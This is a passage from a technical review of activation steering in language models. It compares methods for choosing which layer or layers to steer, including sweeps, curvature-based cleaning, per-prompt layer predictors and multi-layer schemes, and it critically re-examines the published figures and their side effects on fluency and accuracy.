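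Settings that passed at 3 points still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 10 percentage points on average, although the test used only 64 questions and the fall was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Steering also controlled written answers less reliably than multiple-choice ones. It raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but hallucination scores rose slightly whether Raj steered towards hallucination or away from it. Some steered Llama 3.1 responses had not stopped after 4,096 tokens, and Raj removed these cases before judging. The frontier is a good way to reject a bad strength, but someone who wants fluent text should add coherence to the properties it protects.

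### Curvature and the anti-steer rate

A sweep judges layers by how far the behaviour moves. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, also look at how stable the effect is when the vector changes slightly. They pick a word that signals the desired behaviour if the response begins with it, such as "Actually" for correcting a mistaken user, and define a loss:

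L(v) = average over prompts of −log p(target word)

The loss L is low when steering makes the target word likely. Azizi and colleagues take the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the entries of the steering vector v, which they call the steering Hessian. Its eigenvectors are directions in activation space, and each eigenvalue λ gives the curvature of the loss along one of them. A small step of length s along an eigenvector changes the loss by ½λs², on top of any change from the slope. A step of 0.1 therefore adds 0.5 to the loss when λ = 100, but only 0.0005 when λ = 0.1. They call the directions with the largest curvature sharp and those with the smallest flat. They estimate both from 12 prompts, which takes about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics processor.

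The anti-steer rate measures how often steering goes wrong. It is the share of prompts where the target word is less probable than a word that signals the opposite behaviour, averaged over ten steering strengths from 0.25 to 5.

This definition doesn't subtract the result for the unsteered model, so a prompt can count as a failure even when the model preferred the wrong word from the start and steering reduced that preference. Random vectors had anti-steer rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions. A random vector has no obvious reason to push the wrong way more than half the time, so the rate probably reflects the model's starting preferences as well as the steering. The slope in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* avoids this problem because it measures change.

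Azizi and colleagues report the best layer for each behaviour and model. For sycophancy, which they steer towards honest disagreement, it was layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 in Mistral-7B. For positive sentiment, it was layer 21 in Qwen, 16 in Llama and 15 in Mistral. For refusal, it was layer 20 in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral. The best layer appears to vary with the behaviour far more than in Raj's sweep.

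Most of this variation is weak evidence. Each "best" layer is the best of only three, and for sycophancy in Mistral the three were 19, 20 and 21, so the test couldn't have found a middle layer. The layers are also the best for an unusual vector, the part of the difference in means that lies along the 15 flattest directions, rescaled to its original length. Even at these layers, the anti-steer rate for sycophancy was 50% in Qwen, 25% in Llama and 59% in Mistral. Raj tested the same three models at every layer with the whole difference in means and chose layers 18, 16 and 13 for sycophancy. Those layers are a better starting point for adding an ordinary difference in means.

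Curvature alone might be enough to pick the layer without a sweep. The paper proposes computing the Hessian at a few layers, then choosing the one with the lowest anti-steer rate on a small validation set, which still involves steering. But its data allow a rough test of curvature alone, using the condition number, which is the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, ignoring their signs. A low condition number means that the loss is about equally sensitive in all directions. The layer with the lowest condition number was also the best layer in seven of the twelve combinations of model and behaviour, counting one tie. Guessing among three layers would get about four right, but twelve cases are too few to rely on this difference.

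Curvature may be more useful for repairing a vector than for choosing a layer. Removing the part of the vector along the 15 directions of sharpest curvature, which made up only 1% to 5% of its squared length, improved the behaviour score in all 25 conditions tested with generated text. At layer 13 of Mistral, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. A layer can therefore do badly in a sweep because its vector contains a small harmful component, and cleaning the vectors first might change the ranking. However, each vector came from only 20 pairs of examples, far fewer than the 100 to 150 recommended in studies of sample size, so some of what the cleaning removed may be noise that a larger sample would have averaged out.

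*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) chooses the layer without any steering trials. It puts all activation dimensions on a common scale, then, for every pair of examples, subtracts the activation without the trait from the one with it. This gives one point per pair at each layer. The method computes the total length of the shortest network of lines that connects all the points, and steers at the layer where that length is greatest. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average probability of the trait answer was 77.6% without steering, 80.0% at a randomly chosen layer and 83.4% at the layer TopoSteer chose. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, every method of choosing a layer, including random choice, gave between 85.5% and 86%, compared with 85.2% without steering.

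The paper's largest gain came from a variant that first scales every difference to length one. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this variant reached 71.8%, while the standard version reached 64.9%, barely above the unsteered 64.3%. This result fits poorly with the paper's argument that earlier methods fail because they consider only the directions of the differences and ignore their lengths. The score could still save time by helping to choose which layers to test first.

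### Why middle layers usually win

The next table lists the best layers from the sweeps above. It omits the sweeps by Azizi and colleagues because they compared only three layers at a time.

| Model | Layers in model | Best layer | Depth | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 13 | 41% | Panickssery and colleagues |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40 | 14–15 | 35–38% | Panickssery and colleagues |
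| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 30 | 38% | *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15 | 47% | Hao and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 29 | 36% | Hao and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 38–50% | Raj |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 41–47% | Raj |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 14 | 54% | *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 40 | 21 | 53% | *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* |
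| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 17–19 | 61–68% | Raj |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 71% | *PERSONA* |

The Llama and Mistral models all peak between about 35% and 50% of the way through the layers, whatever their size, and the Qwen models peak later. Model family seems to matter more than the number of parameters. A sweep that stopped at the halfway point could miss the peak in a new Qwen model.

Steering at early layers may be weak because the activations there don't yet represent the trait. Panickssery and colleagues plotted activations from Llama-2-7B-Chat along the two dimensions in which they varied most. Answers that refuse and answers that comply overlapped at layer 9 and formed separate groups at layer 10. Other behaviours also separated suddenly, about a third of the way through the layers. Before that point, a difference in means may reflect little except differences in wording.

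If this explanation is right, a vector made at a later layer should still work when added at an early one. Panickssery and colleagues tried this with their layer 13 vector, and it had an even stronger effect at some earlier layers than at layer 13. Early steering therefore seems to fail mainly because of the vectors made at early layers, as it did when Turner and colleagues added "Anger" vectors from different depths at a single layer of GPT-2-XL. The layer 13 result also counts against the idea that later layers undo early steering, since they would have undone this vector too. Some of the extra strength could come from size, because activations tend to be shorter in early layers, which makes the same vector larger relative to them.

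Early layers might also look weak in a sweep at fixed strength because their vectors are too short. Raj separately steered each behaviour at seven depths with the same relative dose, η = 0.2, and measured the change in the other six behaviours. The average change was 0.036 at a depth of 42%, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths, which ranged from 25% to 75%. Depth therefore matters a good deal even when the dose is equal, at least for these indirect effects.

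Panickssery and colleagues suggest that steering in the later layers comes too late because the model has already used the information about the behaviour. The effect of their layer 13 vector dropped steeply when they added it around layer 17 or later, which supports this explanation. Longer activations in later layers would make the same vector relatively smaller, but that would more likely cause a gradual decline than a steep drop. In the main sweep, where every layer had its own vector, the effect was also largest around layer 13.

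Multiple-choice tests, however, may make late layers look weaker than they are. In a balanced question set, the trait answer is A half the time and B the other half, so the letters cancel out in the difference in means. The resulting vector favours neither letter, so it can help only if enough layers remain to work out which one fits the trait. Near the top of the model, almost all that remains is to output a letter. Written responses don't have this problem. In the *PERSONA* sweep, steering at layer 25 of 28 raised the average trait score by 7 points, twice as much as steering at layer 10. For traits that show in wording, such as humour, it seems worth testing later layers than the best ones in the multiple-choice sweeps.

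### The strongest layer and the least damaging one

A sweep at one strength finds the layer where a given push moves the trait furthest. Someone worried about side effects needs the layer that does the least damage for the same change in the trait, and this can be a different layer. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Layer | α | Gain in trait score | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
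| 14 | 1.0 | 18 | 95 |
| 14 | 1.6 | 30 | 90 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 30 | 83 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 42 | 66 |

For a user who needs a trait score gain of 30, layer 14 is a better choice than layer 20 because it reaches that gain with a coherence of 90 rather than 83. This holds even though layer 14 has a weaker effect at every strength in the table, including a gain 12 points smaller at α = 1. This comparison uses the same curves as the one at equal coherence, but it holds the trait score fixed.

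None of the sweeps above compares layers this way. Raj comes closest, but chooses the layer on behaviour alone and runs ability tests only afterwards. It would therefore never run those tests on a neighbouring layer with nearly the same effect on behaviour and half the loss of accuracy.

In Raj's other results, the spillover into other behaviours peaked at a depth of 42%, which is layer 13 in a 32-layer model. Layer 13 was also the best layer in 15 of the 21 behaviour-model combinations across the three 32-layer models. So at an equal dose, the layers that steer most strongly also seem to disturb other behaviours the most.

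On the other hand, a strong layer needs a smaller dose to produce the same effect, and smaller doses did less damage. Across the 56 settings that Raj chose with the 3-point budget, harm to the prediction of ordinary text rose with η, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Whether the strongest layer does the least damage for the same effect depends on which of these matters more. The published numbers don't show which does, because Raj doesn't report how much the steered behaviour moved at each of the seven depths.

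To compare side effects across layers in one model, an engineer can keep the best four layers from the fine stage instead of only the best one. Testing each layer at five strengths, with 200 responses per setting, takes only 4,000 responses. The engineer can then find the strength that gives the required gain at each layer and compare coherence and off-target traits at those strengths.

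## Choosing the layer separately for each prompt

Some prompts may respond better at a layer other than the one that a sweep picks. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, looked for such differences in 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as narcissism, openness or willingness to accept a new goal. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with a difference in means, at every layer and at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question they computed the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour:

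m = log p(trait answer) − log p(other answer)

The question's steerability is the slope of m against α. A steerability of 1.5 means that raising α by 1 multiplies the odds of the trait answer by about 4.5.

Using each question's own best layer, instead of one fixed layer per behaviour, raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. On average, the best layer for a question was 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

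Gadgil and colleagues also built a tiny model to show that the best layer can depend on the input. Its activations have two numbers, and between layers 1 and 2 it replaces negative numbers with zero. The behaviour score rises with the first number. Values between 0 and 16 in the second number lower the score, and values above 16 raise it. The steering vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2.

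For an input with activations (1, −32), steering at layer 1 gives (2, −38), which becomes (2, 0), and the score rises from 1 to 3. Steering at layer 2 gives (2, 4), and the score falls to 0. For an input with activations (1, 16), steering at layer 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0, while steering at layer 2 raises it to 6. The results differ because the second number in the vector helps or hurts depending on what the input already contains. The example proves that the best layer can vary from input to input, but not that it varies much in real models.

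### Why 55% and 86% are upper bounds

These gains come from choosing each question's layer by its score and then reporting the same score. The best of 32 or 40 scores will look good even if no layer is really better for that question. The model's probabilities don't change from run to run, so the noise in these scores comes from features of the question that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that a question's steerability often depended on whether the trait answer was A or B, or Yes or No. In some datasets this explained a large part of the variation between questions, even though the trait answer was A as often as B. If the vector at layer 15 slightly favours B, layer 15 will look best for many questions where B is the trait answer.

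Suppose ten middle layers all have a true steerability of 1.26, the average that Gadgil and colleagues measured for Llama at the fixed layer. Suppose also that irrelevant features make each layer's score vary independently from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The highest of the ten scores will then average about 1.88, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. This looks like a 49% gain, even though no layer is better than another. The 0.4 is invented, but the example shows that luck could account for much of the 55%.

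A researcher can measure how much choosing a layer for each prompt could really help by asking every question twice, with the answer letters swapped the second time. The researcher picks the best layer for each question on the first version and records steerability at that layer on the second, which removes any gain that depends on the letter. This check needs no trained predictor, and if little gain remains, there is no reason to train one.

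### The trained predictor

Someone using a steered model doesn't know which answer shows the trait, so they can't look up the best layer. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network for each behaviour to predict the best layer from the question. They took 400 questions, found the best layer for each with a full sweep, and used an OpenAI text-embedding model to convert each question into 3,072 numbers as input to the network. The table shows average steerability on 500 questions per behaviour that the network had not seen. In the last four rows, the system prompt or the user's message includes an instruction to show the behaviour or not to show it.

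| Prompt | Llama, fixed layer | Llama, predicted layer | Qwen, fixed layer | Qwen, predicted layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1.26 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| System prompt encourages | 1.42 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.69 |
| System prompt discourages | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| User's message encourages | 1.14 | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| User's message discourages | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 1.15 |

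On plain prompts, the predictor raised steerability by 19% in Llama, about a third of the upper bound, and by 12% in Qwen, about a seventh. These gains are more trustworthy than the upper bounds because the predictor chose each layer without seeing the question's scores. The share of questions that moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama, but only from 83% to 85% in Qwen.

With the added sentences, the gains ranged from 14% to 47% in Llama and from 12% to 29% in Qwen. The predictor was trained only on plain prompts, so it can work despite some change in wording. But the test used the same kinds of questions about the same behaviours, so these results don't show how well it would work on new topics.

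The predictor may also have learned to choose a layer based on the order of the answer options rather than the prompt's content. The example prompts in the paper include the lettered options, so the predictor could learn to pick one layer when "Yes" is option A and another when "Yes" is option B. That would raise steerability on multiple-choice questions without helping with written responses.

Some of the variety in the training labels seems to be noise. When Gadgil and colleagues changed each question's label from its best layer to whichever of its top three was most often the best for that behaviour, steerability rose further, from 1.50 to 1.54 in Llama and from 1.68 to 1.75 in Qwen. They also found that steering at each question's second- or third-best layer beat the fixed layer on average, but steering at the fourth-best did not. The fixed layer must therefore be among the top three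 for a good share of questions.

Adapting the vector to the prompt may help more than adapting the layer. Gadgil and colleagues tested Learn to Steer, in which a network predicts the vector from the prompt. At a fixed layer, it reached a steerability of 2.10 in Llama and 1.89 in Qwen, higher than difference-in-means vectors reached even with predicted layers. Predicting the layer as well raised these figures to 2.36 and 2.07. But steerability is measured per unit of α, so longer vectors may explain some of Learn to Steer's advantage and some of the differences between layers.

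### Written answers and fluency

Gadgil and colleagues also tested two datasets without lettered options, one on truthfulness and one on safety. They compared the probabilities of two prewritten answers, so the scores still don't show how the model writes when steered. Predicted layers usually did better than the fixed layer. For safety in Llama, using predicted layers raised steerability from −0.05 to 0.86, although only 56% of questions moved in the right direction. For truthfulness using the difference in means, the reported average scores are identical for Llama and Qwen, at 0.715 for the fixed layer and 0.830 for predicted layers. This is probably a copying error, so these two results deserve little weight.

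They did measure text quality on these two datasets, using GPT-5.5 to rate written responses from 1 to 5 for fluency, repetition and coherence. Every average was above 4.5, with or without steering. This is reassuring for α = 1, the only strength they rated. They did not rate text for the 13 behaviours in the main tests, and they did not measure off-target traits or general ability. A method that steers more strongly at α = 1 without losing fluency may also be better when methods are compared at equal coherence, but the ratings are too close to the maximum to tell.

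### A fixed layer plus one chosen for the prompt

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, combine a fixed layer with one chosen for each prompt. They steer each Big Five personality trait with one direction, which they build from several layers and then restrict to a few dimensions that the traits share.

They choose the fixed layer offline. They run short neutral prompts with no trait words, add a tiny steering vector at one layer, and compare the probabilities of the next token with and without it. Their score for the layer is

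S = λ₁‖p₁ − p₀‖ + λ₂ KL(p₀, p₁) + λ₃ × flip rate

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities before and after steering. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and the flip rate is how often the most likely token changes. The λ values are fixed weights. The layer with the highest S becomes the fixed layer for that trait. For each user prompt, the method steers each layer in turn to find the one where steering changes the logits (the scores from which the model computes its probabilities) the most. It then steers at both layers, with a weight of 0.8 on the fixed layer and 0.2 on the layer chosen for the prompt.

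They set α as high as possible while keeping average fluency at 3.5 or more out of 5. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap in trait score between steering up and steering down averaged 2.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It was smallest for openness (1.2) and largest for agreeableness (3.2). The fluency minimum applied only to the average, so some individual scores fell below it. For low conscientiousness, fluency was 3.4 in Llama and 3.1 in Gemma-3-4B.

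These fluency scores need some caution, because the judge's instructions printed in the paper under the name "fluency" are for rating how strongly the response shows the trait. This is probably a misprint, since steering Llama towards low neuroticism produced a trait score of 1.0 and a fluency score of 5.0, which would make no sense if both scores measured neuroticism. But the actual instructions for judging fluency are unknown.

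At α = 4 in Llama, the largest loss was 2.2 points on MMLU and 6 points on ARC-Challenge. All eleven ARC scores in that table are even whole numbers, as they would be with 50 questions, although the paper reports using 500. If there were only 50, a 6-point loss would be three questions. At α = 6, Ministral-8B lost up to 5.4 points on MMLU and 9 on ARC. The trait experiments used strengths from 4 to 12, so these tests don't cover the top of the range.

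### A large change in output may be damage

Both of these layer choices rely on output sensitivity, meaning how much a small push changes the model's predictions. This measure can rule out layers where steering does nothing, but it doesn't distinguish a change in the trait from damage. Suppose a user asks "How was your day?" and an engineer wants a more extraverted answer. The probabilities below for the first word of the answer are invented, with changes exaggerated for clarity.

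| First word | Unsteered | Steered at layer 12 | Steered at layer 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Fine | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Amazing | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Of | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Steering at layer 12 makes the answer more enthusiastic, while steering at layer 20 mostly makes it start with an odd word. The rule still picks layer 20, because the distance ‖p₁ − p₀‖ is larger there (0.80, versus 0.40 at layer 12), and so is the KL divergence (1.02 versus 0.31). The most likely word changes at both layers.

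Bhandari and colleagues deal with this problem when they choose the vector's sign, but not when they choose the layer. They also use the KL divergence to decide which sign means "more of the trait", but they then check the responses and flip the sign if it is wrong. They report that both steering and general ability declined significantly when the layer chosen for the prompt got more than 30% of the weight. This makes sense if a large change in output is often damage, but it would be surprising if the most sensitive layer were the best place to steer that prompt.

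The rule also adds a vector of the same length at every layer, which may make early layers look more sensitive because their activations are shorter.

A simple test is to apply the rule to a random vector. If the same layers rank highest, the rule is finding layers that are sensitive to any change, whatever the trait. For the offline choice, measuring the change in the trait directly would be better, using steerability on labelled questions or a judge's scores for written responses. The engineer could still use output sensitivity first to discard layers where steering has no effect on the output.

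### What the ablation can separate

Bhandari and colleagues ran an ablation to see how much each of the two layers contributes, comparing the full hybrid with versions that used only one layer. The table shows the average gap between high and low trait scores.

| Model | Both layers | Fixed layer only | Layer chosen for the prompt only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.64 | 1.47 | 0.98 |
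| Gemma-3-4B | 2.80 | 2.06 | 1.60 |

(The paper gives 1.8 for the last figure, but the five trait scores average 1.6.)

The hybrid did best in both models, but it is also the only version that steers at two layers. In Llama, its gap for four of the five traits is within 0.25 points of the sum of the other two versions' gaps, as we would expect if the two layers' effects added together. Bhandari and colleagues don't say whether the single-layer versions ran at full strength or kept their weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the hybrid may also have used more total steering strength. They also don't report fluency scores for the ablation.

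Testing whether adapting to the prompt helps would require a version with two fixed layers, weighted 0.8 and 0.2. Another good control would be to keep the hybrid but give each prompt the second layer chosen for a different prompt. If the trait scores stayed the same, matching layers to prompts would not be helping.

*SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for a method that steers several traits at once. While the model writes, the method picks a layer for each trait at every token, based on how closely the activations there have recently aligned with the trait's vector. It also steers the whole prompt at every layer. The researchers tested a version with the same prompt steering but fixed layers for the response. Most of the improvement over their simpler baseline came from the prompt steering. Choosing layers dynamically raised steerability further,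 but the gain was statistically significant in only one of four combinations of model and vector type. Their rule for choosing layers differs from that of Bhandari and colleagues, but the result shows that gains that seem to come from adaptive layer choice can easily come from another part of the method.

### When a choice per prompt is worth its cost

Gadgil and colleagues describe the added computation for their predictor as minimal. Training takes under a second for the difference in means, and using the predictor adds about a quarter of a second per question in Llama and half a second in Qwen. They don't count the sweep as added computation because choosing a fixed layer also requires one, but a fixed layer needs fewer questions. The predictor's 400 training questions require 400 × 32 × 7 = 89,600 evaluations per behaviour in Llama, while the 50 questions that Panickssery and colleagues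 used would require 11,200.

The difference matters more for written responses, which the model has to generate and a judge has to score. The 89,600 responses would be nearly six times the number in the staged search described earlier. A single response per setting would also give a noisy label, so many layers would be labeled best by chance.

The hybrid needs no labelled questions, but it has to test every candidate layer for every prompt. If the test steers only the last prompt token, the model can reuse the KV cache, and testing 32 layers takes no more compute than generating about 32 extra tokens, which is minor for a long response but significant for a one-word answer.

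Choosing the layer separately for each prompt also makes side effects harder to check. With one fixed layer, an engineer can find a safe strength and test it thoroughly. A predictor may choose among many layers (about 24 in Llama and 35 in Qwen, on average), and the same α may be safe at one layer and ruin the text at another. The engineer would have to set a strength and check coherence and off-target traits for each layer, including those the predictor rarely picks.

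Choosing a layer per prompt therefore makes most sense when the task is narrow, with many similar prompts and clear right answers, as in classification, and the best fixed layer still moves many prompts the wrong way. Even then, it is worth trying a cleaner vector first and checking the potential gain with swapped letters. On current evidence, a well-tested fixed layer is safer for open-ended chat, where side effects matter most.

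## Spreading the steering over several layers

Most of the methods so far add the steering vector at one layer. A strong push there can produce activations that later layers don't normally receive, so several weaker pushes might shift the trait as much with less damage. An engineer could divide one vector, or one total strength, among several layers. They could also compute a separate difference-in-means vector for each chosen layer and add each at full strength. A third option is to train vectors for all layers jointly, so that each accounts for the others. These schemes produce very different total pushes, and a good result for one is weak evidence for the others.

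### Dividing a fixed total strength

In the toy model from the first section, steering with α = 2 added (8, 2) to a token's vector of (2, 3), giving (10, 5). The next layer adds to the second number any amount by which the first exceeds 7, so it changed this to (10, 8). If the engineer instead adds half of the push, (4, 1), before that layer and half after it, the layer receives (6, 4) and changes nothing, because 6 is below 7. The final result is (10, 5), with the same total push but without the unwanted change to the second number. Later layers still receive the full 10, so splitting protects only the layers between the first addition and the last.

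"The same total" can mean the same sum of strengths or the same sum of their squares, which some papers call the energy. If a strength of 2 at one layer is spread evenly over four layers, each layer gets 0.5 when the sum is kept fixed and 1 when the sum of squares is. When the four vectors point the same way, keeping the sum of squares fixed pushes twice as far as keeping the sum fixed.

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, tested several ways of dividing a total. They used MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model neutrally what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else and checks whether the two answers match. Each layer ℓ gets its own direction, made from pairs of honest and dishonest prompts, with a strength that follows a bell curve:

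α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / (2σ²))

μ is the centre layer and σ sets the width. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, the strength is 1 at layer 16, about 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and about 0.14 at layers 8 and 24.

The researchers compared a bell curve of steering strengths across layers with three other ways to allocate the same total strength: equal strengths at all layers, random strengths, and equal strengths in a band around the best single layer. The bell curve gave the most honest answers in both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the curve had an advantage, because the researchers had tuned its centre and width on a quarter of the benchmark, while a uniform split has nothing to tune.

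The comparison with a single layer is less clear. The table gives honesty scores for three of the seven models.

| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Góral and colleagues describe the two methods as having the same budget, but they tuned the single layer's strength and the curve's width separately. The best single-layer setting in Llama-3.1-8B had a strength of 2, while the strengths in a bell curve with a peak of 1 and σ = 4 add up to about 10. The curve may have done better mainly because it steered more strongly overall. In both Qwen models, a tuned single layer did worse than no steering, which is odd because a very small strength would have done almost no harm. Either the tuning didn't try such strengths or the tuning questions didn't represent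 the rest well. The paper reports no fluency scores, so it doesn't show whether spreading the steering over several layers reduces damage.

### Why full vectors overcount

Adding every layer's own difference in means at full strength counts the contributions of earlier layers more than once. The residual stream is a running total, so the difference at layer 20 already contains what layers 1 to 19 contributed.

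Suppose a model has three layers, and the average difference between texts with and without the trait, measured along the trait direction, is 1 after the first layer, 3 after the second and 6 after the third. An engineer who adds the full difference at each layer pushes the residual stream by 1 + 3 + 6 = 10, although the real difference after the last layer is only 6. Adding only the increase at each layer (1, 2 and 3) gives a total of 6.

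The excess grows with the number of layers. If the difference rises by 1 at each of 32 layers, the full vectors sum to 528, which is 16.5 times the final difference of 32. Lowering α can correct the final total, but the totals at earlier layers will still be wrong. In the three-layer model, α = 0.6 gives the right total of 6 after the last layer, but only 0.6 after the first and 2.4 after the second, where the real differences are 1 and 3.

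Later layers respond to the change, but these sums assume that they pass it on untouched. The next table shows the final push in the three-layer model when each later layer increases or reduces the incoming change by half.

| Vectors added | Passed on unchanged | Amplified by half | Half removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full differences (1, 3, 6) | 10 | 12.75 | 7.75 |
| Increments (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

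So even the increments can be too large or too small. Heyman and Vandeputte's distinction between a layer's accumulated and local effects explains why. They study how a prompt that asks for a trait changes the activations of the response. The accumulated effect is the whole difference between the layer's activations with and without that prompt. To find the local effect, they give the layer the prompted activations from the layer below, but replace those of the trait instruction with activations from an unsteered run. They then compare the result with the real prompted activations, which isolates what this layer adds by attending to the instruction.

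In the amplifying example, the second layer's increment is 2. The layer adds 0.5 of this in response to the earlier change, and the other 1.5 is its local effect. The third layer's local effect is also 1.5. Adding 1, 1.5 and 1.5 at the three layers reproduces the differences of 1, 3 and 6 exactly.

Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements also suggest why steering at one well-chosen layer can work. They tested three models and three traits. For two of the models, they used the layers selected by Chen and colleagues' sweep. In eight of the nine combinations, the layer used for single-layer steering was the last one with a large local effect, or the one just after it. A vector taken there contains most of what the earlier layers contributed. More active layers alternated with layers where the prompt had almost no local effect except on the first few tokens of the question, so neither a uniform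 split nor a bell curve across layers matches the pattern.

### Adding full vectors at two or three layers

A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers to steer, too many to test each one. *LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each layer using the activations already collected to make the steering vectors, then steers at the highest-scoring layers. The score is the sum of discriminability and consistency. Discriminability is the share of the variation along the steering vector that comes from the difference between the trait examples and the others. If the trait examples have values of 5 and 7 along the vector and the others have 1 and 3, the variance between the groups is 4 and the variance within them is 1, so discriminability is 4/5. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference in activations between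 the two examples in each pair.

This rule scores layers one at a time, so it tends to select adjacent layers. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it selected three consecutive layers for each of the six behaviours that Nguyen and colleagues tested. The vectors at consecutive layers are likely to be similar, so adding all three is probably close to adding one of them at α = 3.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, TopoSteer, also adds a full difference in means at each layer it selects. The table shows the average probability of the trait answer over the six behaviours and the average perplexity of generated text.

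| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, three layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3B | 66.7% | 72.8% | 81.4% | 80.5% | 25.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6% | 83.4% | 84.3% | 85.9% | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3% | 64.9% | 60.9% | 61.1% | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 83.7% | 3.7 | 7.9 |

Steering at a second layer clearly helped in Llama-3B, and perplexity barely changed in either Llama model. In Qwen-32B, steering at three layers more than doubled perplexity and raised the probability of the trait answer by only one point. In Qwen-3B, it raised perplexity and made the trait answer less likely. In a fifth model, Qwen-7B, the probability rose by less than a point regardless of the number of layers steered, while perplexity averaged 18.7 instead of 11.3.

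Every vector had α = 1, so each extra layer also increased the total steering strength. The table therefore doesn't show whether steering two layers at α = 1 is better than steering one layer at α = 2. In Llama-8B, three random layers from the middle third reached 85.8%, almost the same as TopoSteer's 85.9% and LayerNavigator's 86.4%. This suggests that much of the gain in Llama-8B came from stronger steering. The choice of layers did matter in Llama-3B, where the random layers reached only 73.4%.

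Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons and tied in one. Their count matches the averages only if the better of TopoSteer's two versions is counted in each comparison. The standard version won seven, lost seven and tied one.

The other version, which scales every difference to length one, did even better in Qwen-3B with more layers, rising from 71.8% with one to 79.7% with three. But it selected the model's last layer first for all six behaviours. A vector added at the output of that layer shifts the balance between "Yes" and "No" in much the same way for every question. When "Yes" is the trait answer for half the questions, such a shift can raise the average mainly by correcting a general bias towards one of the two words, so part of the gain may have little to do with the traits.

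Steering lowered MMLU accuracy and raised perplexity in different models. When Nguyen and colleagues steered conscientiousness at three layers with the standard version, accuracy fell by 3.1 points in Llama-3B and 1.3 points in Llama-8B, but by less than 0.2 points in Qwen-3B and Qwen-32B. Perplexity rose clearly in the Qwen models but not in the Llama models, so measuring only one of the two would have missed the damage in half of the models.

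They also tried adding the layers one by one. After steering the first layer, they ran all the examples through the steered model, made new vectors and chose the next layer. With three layers, the standard version's results changed by at most 0.4 points in four models and fell by 2.4 points in Llama-3B. This lets the later vectors adapt to the changed model, but it probably doesn't remove the overcounting. The steered model adds the same vector to examples with and without the trait, so most of the addition cancels when one set is subtracted from the other to make the next vector.

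To remove the overlap, the engineer could steer only the examples without the trait. The next vector would then be the remaining gap between the average of these steered examples and the average of the unsteered examples with the trait. In the amplifying example above, this gives vectors of 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which are the local effects. Each added layer requires one more pass over half of the examples, but no training.

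Nguyen and colleagues also compared TopoSteer with the method in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026), which chooses several layers for each prompt, much as Gadgil and colleagues choose one. Its average probability of the trait answer, over all five models and one to three layers, was 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer, and its perplexity was slightly higher (14.5 versus 13.8). It took almost twice as long to run and needed 200 labelled questions per behaviour.

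### Training the vectors together

The best evidence for steering at many layers comes from Heyman and Vandeputte, who trained a vector for every layer. They recorded the model's activations under a prompt that asks for the trait, then trained the vectors so that the model matched those activations as closely as possible without the prompt. The training adjusts all the vectors at once to minimise the squared error summed over all layers. This discourages a late vector from repeating what the earlier ones supply, because any excess increases the error. For comparison, they trained a vector for a single layer to reduce the error at that layer and all later ones.

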